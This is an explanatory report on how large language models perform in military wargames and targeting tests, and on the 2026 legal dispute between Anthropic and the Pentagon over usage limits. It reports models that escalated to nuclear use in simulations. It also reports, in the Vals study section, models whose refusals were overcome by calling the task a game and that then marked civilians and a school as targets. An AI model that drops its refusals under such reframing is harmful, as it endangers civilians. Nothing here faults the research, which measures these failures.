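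Congress has dealt with a similar problem in nuclear technology. The Atomic Energy Commission built America's nuclear weapons, promoted civilian nuclear power and licensed the reactors, until Congress moved licensing to a separate commission in the 1970s. The comparison isn't exact, because private companies build frontier models and the NSA can't formally license them. But it shows that a government can keep its experts and keep buying the technology while a separate body makes the regulatory decisions.

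Using and testing models teaches officials things that a regulator needs to know. In October CAISSI, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling agents that escape their controls during training or evaluation, drawing partly on CAISSI's experience of running secure tests, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. A government with no hands-on experience would have struggled to write them.

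Purchasing rules let the government make some demands binding without a new law. GSA already writes data-protection terms into its agreements, and it could refuse to buy from developers that reject independent testing. Such a rule would reach only companies that want federal business, and it would work only if agencies were prepared to stop using a tool their staff rely on. Agencies would also have to enforce the terms, and their record on high-impact AI is poor. OMB told them exactly what to document before deployment, but most high-impact systems went into service without complete documentation.

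## How well do large models perform in military tasks?

The Pentagon has not published error rates for the language models it uses in intelligence and targeting, so the public evidence comes mostly from researchers who gave commercial models simulated military tasks. Shoker and Dorsey (2026) write in *Testing the Limits* that AI companies set most of their own safety standards, and that the tests a model must pass before sale don't cover the law of war or support for military decisions. Sarah Shoker used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team.

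In some experiments, a model plays a national leader in a crisis. In others, it chooses or marks targets, which is closer to how armed forces use LLMs.

### Models in charge of nations

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) tested how five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, behaved when put in charge of simulated countries. In each run, one model played all eight nations for 14 turns. Every turn, each nation could send private messages and pick from a fixed list of actions that ranged from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. The researchers ran each model ten times from each of three starting points (a calm world, an invasion and a cyberattack) and scored how violent its choices were. All five models, which their developers have since replaced, tended to escalate in patterns that were hard to predict, and in rare cases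 a model launched nuclear weapons.

No people played that game, so it can't show whether the models were more aggressive than human leaders would have been. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared models with people. More than 100 national-security experts advised an American president in a fictional crisis with China, set in 2026. They had two moves in which to protect American service members, limit the damage to a carrier strike group and keep the crisis from growing. Models including GPT-4 played the same game. The designers made sure no action was clearly best, so they could measure only how far the models' choices differed from the experts'.

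People and models agreed on a good deal, but the models were more aggressive. Changing the scenario altered their choices significantly, while telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not. A planner would therefore learn little from such a model about how a particular rival would behave.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London used newer models and longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on those of the Cold War. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

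Models used nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95%), according to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). Most of this use was tactical, and strategic nuclear attacks were rare. Payne also found that threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, and that no model gave way or withdrew, even when losing badly. At most, models reduced the level of violence.

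Claude won eight of its 12 games against the other models, GPT-5.2 won six and Gemini won four. Claude won every open-ended game but only a third of those with a deadline, while GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games and 75% of those with a deadline. These samples are tiny. The totals imply that GPT-5.2 played only four open-ended games and eight with a deadline. The scenario also determined whether a game had a deadline, so other differences between the scenarios may explain some of the change.

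Still, GPT-5.2 seems to be the model that Payne describes as passive in open-ended games but willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant defeat. A buyer who tested it only without deadlines would have wrongly concluded that it was passive.

### What the wargames can and can't show

The prompts account for some of the aggression. Both Rivera and Payne told a model that it was a national leader and gave it a list of options that included nuclear weapons. In Payne's games, each turn also had a small chance of an "accident" that replaced a model's choice with a more escalatory one. No one has shown how much less violent the same models would be with different options.

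The games also have no real stakes. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) cites a hypothesis from research on human wargames that abstract, computer-assisted games lead to more escalation, including nuclear use, because they hide the ethical consequences of war. If that is true of people, some of the models' escalation may also come from the format of the games.

In the games, small changes in framing can greatly change what a model chooses, and this has held from the models of 2024 to those of 2026. Each team used its own rules, so the results can't show whether models are getting more or less aggressive.

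A more basic limit of these wargames is that no armed force is publicly known to have given an LLM the role of a president. The best-documented users have it search and summarise reports. An assistant like this does harm by omitting, inventing or mistranslating an important line, and wargames don't measure those errors. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told Democracy Now! that an Associated Press investigation had found that a model used by the Israeli military mistranslated an Arabic word for "payment" as "payload", and that people ended up on a target list as a result.

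Rivera and colleagues argued that their results also matter for models used as assistants, because a commander with a great deal of complicated information may come to rely on a model's advice and carry it out with little thought. The model would then in practice be making the decisions. Whether this happens depends at least as much on the commander as on the model.

### Choosing targets from a list

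Toby Drinkall, of the Oxford Internet Institute, adapted Rivera's simulation to study targeting. He ran GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 through a 14-turn air conflict with six nations. Each model completed 30 runs, with ten set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East. Each nation took three actions a turn from a list of 30. The list included five strikes on civilian sites, such as a hospital or a refugee camp, and five on "dual-use" sites, such as bridges and power stations, which serve both soldiers and civilians.

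On his main measure, Llama averaged 3.47 strikes on purely civilian sites per simulation and Gemini averaged 0.90. Each simulation contained 252 choices (six nations taking three actions each per turn for 14 turns), and a model picking at random from the list would have made about 42 such strikes. Even Llama made less than a tenth as many. But the law of war forbids all deliberate attacks on civilian objects, so even Gemini's rate is too high.

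Drinkall also gave each civilian or dual-use strike an expected number of civilian casualties, from five for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The average rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. He based each value on just three historical attacks and warns that the values are useful only for comparing models. He concludes that a military that picks a model is also picking a level of legal and moral risk. The nearly fourfold gap between Llama and Gemini supports this conclusion, though the ranking may change with the next update of either model.

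Models can often state the rules that they break in such games. In December 2025, minutes after GenAI.mil opened, a user asked it about a hypothetical commander who orders a second missile to kill two survivors of a strike on a suspected drug boat. It answered that the order would be clearly illegal and that a service member would have to disobey it, according to Futurism's *Hegseth's New Pentagon AI*. The report relied on a Reddit post, but a military source told Straight Arrow News that they had received a similar answer. The platform offered only Gemini at the time, and a Gemini model had chosen strikes on civilian sites in Drinkall's simulations.

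Written tests of military law need careful interpretation. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics regulations, according to gentic.news. A good score would show that a model can recognise the right rule among the options, but not that it applies the rule in the middle of a long task when nobody has asked about the law. Li, Wang and colleagues argue in *WARBENCH* that current benchmarks overestimate models because most ignore legal limits, incomplete information and the weak computers available in the field.

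### The Vals AI test

In the most recent experiment, published on 17 November as Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov asked models to find people and targets in drone and satellite images. Vals is a San Francisco company that evaluates AI models, and its customers include parts of the US government. It tested 14 models from eight developers in three exercises, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026). The researchers asked the models to mark possible targets or to report whether people were visible, according to UA.News' *Vals finds AI can label civilians as targets*. They didn't ask the models to decide on strikes, because the models usually rejected such requests.

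For the drone exercise, Vals built a virtual battlefield in eastern Ukraine with nearly 200 camera views. Some models repeatedly marked ambulances, medics treating the wounded, journalists in press vests and soldiers with their hands up, according to Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*, an Albanian account of the study. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro marked at least one target in 79% of its trials and Claude Opus 5.5 in 71%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 6%, but in 92% when the researchers described the task as a game.

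Vals also used satellite images of the Minab school from 2024 and 2025, one of which showed a playground with children. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a military target in 22 of 32 trials (69%), more often than any other model. OpenAI's models never marked it in the plain version of the test, but three of them did so 9, 11 and 13 times when given the game description, according to VTC News' *Nhiều mô hình AI nhận nhầm dân thường là mục tiêu*. They may therefore have left the school unmarked in the plain version because they tended not to mark anything, rather than because they interpreted the image better.

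Claude's 69% comes from one school, which stands beside a real military compound, and the 32 trials were not independent because they used only a few images of it. Vals did not have human analysts look at the same images. An Anthropic spokesperson said the study tested image recognition, not Claude's competence in any real operation, according to NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*. That is fair, since Vals used public versions of the models without the databases and reviewers that accompany a model in Maven. The result also does not show what caused the real strike.

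The finding about refusals seems more solid than the one about the school. No safety filter blocked any of the researchers' requests, and a model that had refused often complied once it was told the scenario was a game. Anthropic and OpenAI both said their rules already forbid such uses and that they were developing more safeguards. Vals thinks general-purpose models are too slow to guide a drone in real time. It worries more about people using them to label large amounts of combat video, which could then be used to train a smaller, faster targeting system.

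More capable models may make fewer errors of this kind. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026) describes a simulation in which an LLM directs drones that defend an area against intruders. In the published examples, a low-cost model sent defenders after a civilian camera drone, while a near-frontier model recognised such drones and advised leaving them alone. These examples don't show how often either model makes such errors. Greater capability also doesn't guarantee better performance, since Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the most capable models available when it did worst on the Minab school.

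### How people respond to a machine's answer

Armed forces answer worries about errors by saying that a person reviews the output. This only works if the reviewer is willing to disagree with the output. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. This bias can lead knowledgeable people to make obvious mistakes.

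Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) is the largest experiment on automation bias in a military context. They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task, with advice from either a person or an AI system. They varied the task's difficulty and how competent the adviser was said to be, and both affected the results.

Horowitz and Kahn report that people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course could therefore make reviewers worse by moving them from mild distrust to too much trust. The participants were members of the public and no lives depended on their answers, so the size of the effect could be quite different among trained analysts.

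Horowitz (2026) expects that automation bias may become less likely as people gain experience with AI, but when adoption is fast, many users are new to the system. If Palantir is right that the number of Maven users doubles every six months, at least half of them at any time have used it for less than six months.

Experience with older systems suggests the problem occurs in combat. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Kahn and colleagues, whose case studies include Army and Navy air defence, recommend better training, design and procedures. Reviewers also can't rely on a machine's confidence scores to flag its errors. In 2021 an Air Force general described an experimental target-recognition program that was right about 25% of the time in unfamiliar conditions while reporting 90% confidence,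 according to HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting*. The program was a narrow image classifier, not an LLM, but a reviewer who checked only its low-confidence answers would have missed most of its mistakes.

Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute, uses automation bias to argue that decision support differs little from autonomous weapons. She says that if Anthropic thinks its models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons, they are also too unreliable to support decisions about targets. This goes a little too far, because a reviewer who catches even some of the errors makes the combined system safer than the model alone, and the more they catch, the safer it is.

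### A thousand nominated targets

Suppose a system nominates 1,000 targets and 5% of them, or 50, are wrong. (These numbers are invented.) Careful reviewers who catch 80% of the errors stop 40 and let 10 through. Hurried reviewers who catch half stop 25 and let 25 through. The model is equally accurate in both cases, but hurried review results in two and a half times as many wrongful strikes.

The number of wrong targets that pass review is N × e × (1 − c), where N is the number of targets nominated, e is the share that are wrong and c is the share of those that reviewers catch. The table applies this formula to a few more cases and assumes, generously, that reviewers never reject a correct target.

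| Case | Nominated | Wrong | Share of errors caught | Wrong targets approved | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful review | 1,000 | 50 | 80% | 10 | 1.0% |
| Hurried review | 1,000 | 50 | 50% | 25 | 2.6% |
| Hurried review, twice as many targets | 2,000 | 100 | 50% | 50 | 2.6% |
| Careful review, but half the errors are in records that reviewers trust | 1,000 | 50 | 40% | 30 | 3.1% |
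| No model, fewer targets, more errors in each | 200 | 20 | 80% | 4 | 2.2% |

If the list doubles and the review is still hurried, 50 wrong targets pass review, the same number as if nobody had reviewed the original list.

If half of the 50 errors are in records that reviewers have no reason to doubt, reviewers who catch 80% of the other errors still let 30 of the 50 through. In this case, which resembles Minab, a second source of information would help reviewers more than extra time.

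The last row shows how both sides of the argument about precision could be right. An official could truthfully say that targeting had become more accurate, even though more civilians had died by mistake. Compared with people working without a model, the model and its careful reviewers cut the share of mistaken strikes by about half, from 2.2% to 1.0%, but the number of mistaken strikes rises from four to ten because there are many more strikes.

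The example also shows that it is hard to judge reviewers from the outside. The careful reviewers rejected 4% of the list and the hurried ones 2.5%, but someone who saw only those figures could not tell which group was doing its job. Planting known errors in the list and counting how many the reviewers find would be more informative. Airports test luggage screeners similarly, by adding false images of weapons to the scans.

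Real reviewers may have far less time than "hurried" suggests. Shoker and Dorsey recount that some Israeli soldiers reportedly had 20 seconds to validate each target from a list of 37,000. The list may not have come from an LLM, but a reviewer's time is just as short whatever software produced it.

### The case that models help

There is fairly good evidence that large models can analyze intelligence faster than people. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) tested models on invented social-media posts from two fictional protest movements. The models had to work out which accounts belonged to the same person and who was worth watching. A typical case had about 37,000 words, which would take an analyst about two and a half hours just to read. Claude Mythos Preview produced a complete assessment in about 11 minutes.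 The posts were somewhat artificial, and the comparison leaves out the time a person would need to check the model's answer.

Anthropic also tested how well its models could work out where photographs were taken. Mythos Preview's median error was 37 km, compared with 151 km for champion players of GeoGuessr, an online location-guessing game, though the players had used different pictures. An error of 37 km would help an analyst decide where to look next but is far too large for targeting a strike. Because a model can be accurate enough for one step of an intelligence task and not for the next, its accuracy has to be judged separately for each step.

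Models might also reduce the number of reports that people miss. At Minab, an analyst's note about the school was in a separate system. A model could have shown it to a reviewer, but only if it had been given a connection between the systems, which people lacked. This is the strongest argument for using LLMs in targeting, because the reviewer never saw the information. But nobody has published a test of how often models find such notes.

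The evidence for the most important claim, that AI saves civilian lives, is weak. The Pentagon told Congress that its centre for protecting civilians had developed a layer of civilian data for Maven and an AI assistant. It said these tools cut the time to validate such data by 97% in an Army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey point out that nobody has independently verified the figure, and that it measures speed, not accuracy. The centre shrank from about 40 staff to nine during 2025, so few people remain to develop or check the tools.

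Casualty counts can't settle the question either. Airwars recorded nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran in the first 40 days of the war, but nobody knows how many there would have been in the same campaign without AI. Airwars has also read hundreds of the American military's own assessments of civilian harm and found that they did not examine the technology used to select targets. These assessments therefore wouldn't show whether Maven had caused mistaken strikes or prevented them.

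### What errors mean for regulation

A regulator that tested only the model would miss much of the risk. A licence based on the 5% error rate in the example would treat the careful and the hurried reviewers as equally safe. Shoker and Dorsey argue for testing the model together with its data, its interface, the people who use it and how fast they work. They would also require states to prove before deployment that a system can operate within the law. This would be demanding, since test results from one theatre of war may not hold in another, but without such tests the evidence would have to come from real strikes.

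Some people in the military-law debate see testing as a way to use AI more. Callahan (2025) argues in *The Practical Role of ‘Test and Evaluation’ in Military AI* that testing can help the American military use AI in line with the law of armed conflict. A government that believes its AI systems save lives has a good reason to want test results.

Refusals by a company's model are a poor substitute for such a test, because researchers in the Vals study overcame many of them by describing the task differently. Only the state that runs a system on a classified network can measure how many errors its reviewers catch, so a rule that bound only developers would not cover the party that has the necessary data.

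The possibility of better models complicates the case for a pause. In the example, a new model that cut the error rate from 5% to 2% would reduce the number of wrong targets that get past hurried reviewers from 25 to 10. A military could fairly object that a training pause had denied it this improvement. But it could get the same result from the old model by giving its reviewers enough time to catch 80% of the errors. A new model also wouldn't correct an outdated record, and if commanders responded to its accuracy by nominating two and a half times as many targets, mistaken strikes would return to 25. A limit on use, such as a minimum review time or a required second source for each target, could reduce errors during a training pause.

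## Who decides what a military may do with a company's model?

Somebody has to set and enforce limits on military use, such as a minimum review time. American developers wrote the first limits for commercial models into their usage policies, the rules on what customers may do with a model. The Pentagon also has its own directives, and Congress can overrule both the developers and the Pentagon. In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon went to court over two of Anthropic's limits, and each side won one case.

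### How developers loosened their bans

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses. OpenAI then deleted the phrase but kept a ban on using its models to harm people or develop weapons. It said it wanted to allow national-security work, such as a project with the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, on securing open-source software. By December it had agreed to work with Anduril, which makes military drones, on defences against enemy drones.

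In June 2024 Anthropic began letting selected government agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, but kept its bans on weapons design, domestic surveillance and malicious cyber operations for those agencies. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that by January 2026 Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon's suppliers permitted offensive cyber operations.

Meta's rules for its Llama models also banned military use. In November 2024, days after Reuters reported on ChatBIT, a Chinese military chatbot built on Llama, Meta made an exception for American national-security agencies and their contractors. In 2018, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms. It dropped both promises in February 2025, arguing that democracies should lead in AI.

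The companies gave reasons of principle for their new policies, but they also stood to win military contracts, and three of the four (all but Meta) won Pentagon contracts in the summer of 2025. No regulator had to approve the changes, because each company was editing its own policy.

### "Any lawful use"

The dispute with Anthropic began in the autumn of 2025, when the company and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause that let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

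Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons and surveillance for different reasons. It considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous weapons, an objection that a good enough model would remove. Its objection to surveillance gets stronger as models improve. It thought existing law had not anticipated what AI can do with information about Americans, and that Claude might collect more of that information than the user intended.

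On 9 January 2026 Hegseth made the clause a general rule, ordering officials in his AI strategy memo to include "any lawful use" language in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's Emil Michael were already exchanging draft wording by email, and continued until March.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and everyone affiliated with it, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Judge Rita Lin, who later heard the California case, noted that the threats were contradictory, because the first treated Anthropic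 as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

On 26 February, Amodei publicly refused to grant the access the Pentagon wanted, saying Anthropic could not "in good conscience" do so. He accepted that the Pentagon, not a private company, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he said current technology could not support some uses safely and reliably.

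At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for those that depended on it. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even unrelated business. On 2 March Michael wrote the memo that justified the designation, in which he called Anthropic a "hostile party". Hegseth signed formal determinations against the company under two separate laws the next day. On the morning of 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here" on contract wording.

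### One label, two laws

Both laws let officials exclude a supplier whose products pose a "supply chain risk", but they define the term differently. Congress passed the older one, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2011, after a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to get into classified Pentagon networks, according to Lawfare, a legal publication on national security. The newer one, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

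| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, "or otherwise subvert" | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, "or otherwise manipulate" |
| What an exclusion covers | The Pentagon's national security systems | The agency's contracts, and subcontracts for its work |
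| Where a supplier can sue | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result for Anthropic | Won, 27 August 2026 | Lost 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court weighed a financial risk to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

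In California, Lin held that Anthropic did not meet the definition in § 3252, because an adversary who subverts a system is an enemy acting covertly and Anthropic had openly insisted on a contract term. She also found that Hegseth had no power under § 3252 to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. The Pentagon conceded procedural errors. The law requires officials to find that no less drastic measure is reasonably available, but the Pentagon's records did not show which ones it had considered. Lin also held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair process before acting.

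The other ruling is the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), No. 26-1049. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude in the ordinary sense of the word, because training it to refuse certain tasks shapes its design and stops it from doing some things that a government user might want. Katsas accepted that the company had "noble intentions" but held that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The Pentagon then needed only a reasonable fear that Claude would fail to perform. The majority also read ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope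 Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and so covers only subversive or deceptive acts. Under a broader reading, she wrote, a contractor that enforces a limit the Secretary dislikes must give in or risk "being designated a national security threat" (quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

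The two laws do differ in the phrase "any person", but that phrase determines only who can pose a risk. The law could still require a person who isn't an adversary to do something hostile to qualify, so the majority's result depends almost entirely on its very broad reading of one verb. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* points out that a software company able to cut off a customer for not paying could now count as a supply-chain risk. Almost every AI developer could count as one too, since they all train their models to refuse some requests, so the Secretary can choose which of them to exclude.

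### Where the courts saw the facts differently

The two rulings' definitions are compatible. Katsas said he did not dispute Lin's finding that Anthropic lacked a bad motive, because § 4713 didn't require one. The rulings' accounts of what happened are harder to reconcile.

The D.C. Circuit relied on past refusals, saying that Claude's restrictions had stopped the model "on more than one occasion" from doing what government users asked. In the best-documented case, in 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners arranged suitable access. The Pentagon used a separate version, Claude Gov, so the incident is weak evidence of how Claude would behave in a military operation.

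The majority also cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed Claude to be used in an overseas operation. According to Michael, an Anthropic executive had questioned that use in a conversation with a software supplier. In the California case, nobody disputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designations that Anthropic had no objection. The D.C. Circuit nonetheless thought the episode had left the department uncertain whether Claude would work when needed.

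The most important disagreement is about enforcement. Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". Lin found that the two limits were purely contractual and that Anthropic could not enforce them technically. Both can be true of different copies of Claude, because Anthropic can't change a copy that the Pentagon already runs but could train the next one to refuse more. Hegseth wants new models in service within 30 days of their release, so the Pentagon could be using the retrained model soon after it comes out.

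The Pentagon tests each model before using it, and Lin noted that its records did not explain why those tests would miss a hidden change. The tests might miss one, because testers can try only the situations they think of, and a model might refuse in one they didn't anticipate. But this is true of every developer's models, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

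The courts also disagreed about the government's motive. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of a critic. The D.C. Circuit found no causal link between Anthropic's advocacy and its exclusion, because the Pentagon had kept doing business with the company through years of such advocacy and acted only when the contract talks failed. The courts differed partly because they were reviewing different actions. Lin reviewed Trump's and Hegseth's posts, which referred to a "woke company" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", as well as the formal designation under § 3252, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion under § 4713. A refusal to sign a contract explains that exclusion well, but not why Hegseth tried to stop a contractor from using Claude in its civilian business.

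Together, the rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but they don't allow the wider boycott or the ban on its use by all federal agencies. Lin's injunction is permanent, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, and in October the General Services Administration expanded its discount agreement for Claude, even though the Pentagon had excluded the model as a security risk. Steptoe noted that as of 19 October the Pentagon had not posted the formal exclusion order it needs to apply the ban broadly.

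On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Its supporters include Leon Panetta, a former CIA director and defence secretary (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no broad legal question (Foretek, 2026). Federal appeal rules let a party answer such a petition only if the court asks it to, so at least some of the judges were probably interested.

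The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably rehear the case. He cites three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings in favour of the executive. That is a small sample, and appeals courts reject most petitions for rehearing. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, another law firm, also thinks the odds are better than usual, because of the dissent and the conflict with California.

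### Should the state or the supplier decide?

The government's best argument is about accountability. Voters can remove a president who uses AI badly in a war, but they have no say in who runs Anthropic. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, argues that a company can't expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". The D.C. Circuit ended its opinion on a similar point. It described two frightening possibilities, a constrained model that shuts down in the middle of an operation and an unconstrained one that invents targets, and said that weighing them is a job for "the President and the Secretary of War" (reproduced in RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic*, 2026).

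Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. Lin saw this as an offer of flexibility, but an officer facing an incoming missile would have little time to call. The history of usage policies also helps the government's case, since companies that can drop a ban whenever they like aren't very dependable guardians of the public interest.

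A supplier knows things about its product that the buyer doesn't. If a manufacturer believes a component will fail in a certain use, it can normally decline to sell it for that use, and a buyer who disagrees can go elsewhere. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another company, and Hegseth said he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. A refusal to sell is a veto only if the buyer has no alternative. The Pentagon came close to having none for a few months, because Claude was the model it had built into its classified systems, but that resulted from its own purchasing decisions.

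In *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make*, Özden (2026) makes a constitutional case for the supplier. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not force a web designer to create wedding websites whose message she rejected. Özden argues that Anthropic would have had to create new models that would carry out surveillance and autonomous killing, and that the government can't compel that either. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own evidence in California. If the two limits existed only in the contract, the company could have met the Pentagon's demand by deleting two clauses, without creating a new model.

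Anthropic never contested who commands the armed forces, though much of the public argument was about that. The harder disagreement is over whether it is enough to require that the military's uses of a model be lawful. For example, American agencies can buy location data from commercial brokers instead of getting the warrant they would otherwise need, and a model could combine such records into a profile of almost anyone. Someone who expects Congress to close such gaps soon has little need for a company's limits, but a person who doubts it may want them even while agreeing that a company is the wrong body to set them.

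The accountability argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another company, but the Pentagon hardly needed a security law to do that. As Lawfare put it, the government "doesn't need extraordinary powers to break up with a vendor". But an exclusion also covers copies of Claude inside a subcontractor's software, which a cancelled contract does not. That is a fair reason to use § 4713, if Anthropic's limits threatened operations at all.

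### What the other developers accepted

Hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement. The terms it had published by July 2026 allow the Pentagon to use its models for all lawful purposes. They also limit the two uses that concerned Anthropic: the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, and the Pentagon may not intentionally use them for domestic surveillance of Americans.

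The weapons clause depends on rules that the Pentagon writes, so it forbids nothing in cases where no policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to those rules as they stood at signing, so a later change would not loosen it. The published text partly supports this, because it cites the main directive by date. The word "intentionally" in the surveillance clause leaves room for the kind of accident that worried Anthropic, in which a model gathers more about Americans than anyone intended.

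OpenAI relies more on technical control than on contract wording. If it runs its own safety software around the model, as it says, it has a way to notice forbidden use, which Anthropic lacked. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called this "safety theater". He had just lost the business to OpenAI, which is a reason to discount his opinion, but outsiders can't check OpenAI's account either. The arrangement is also odd given the D.C. Circuit's ruling, because a developer that can block requests while a model is running has more power to "manipulate" it than Anthropic, which can't reach its model at all. The difference between the two companies is that OpenAI agreed to the clause.

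Less is known about Google's terms. An unconfirmed report says Google must help adjust its safety filters at the government's request. If that is right, the government decides how strict the filters are. In February 2026 xAI reportedly accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work. Hegseth's January memo is better evidence than either report. It requires an "all lawful use" clause in every AI contract, so the companies that signed agreements for classified networks in May presumably accepted it in some form. They may also have won side terms, such as the human-oversight provision that one of them reportedly has.

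### The Pentagon's limits on itself

If the law and Pentagon policy define what a supplier must allow, their content matters. The main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each strike, although press accounts often describe Pentagon policy that way. A commander who sets a weapon's search area, target type and time limit, and then lets it choose targets, may satisfy the directive.

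Its main safeguard is that senior officials must review most autonomous weapons twice, before development begins and again before troops receive them. They check, among other things, that the weapon works in realistic conditions and that operators can stop any unintended behavior. Some defensive systems are exempt, such as operator-supervised systems that protect ships from sudden missile attacks. The deputy secretary can also waive the review when the military need is urgent.

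The directive is the Pentagon's best-known rule on autonomy, but it covers weapons and so leaves out most of what armed forces are known to do with LLMs. A program that ranks targets for a person to approve is not a weapon system and needs no such review. The directive also explicitly excludes cyber tools, even fully autonomous ones such as an agent that breaks into a foreign network by itself.

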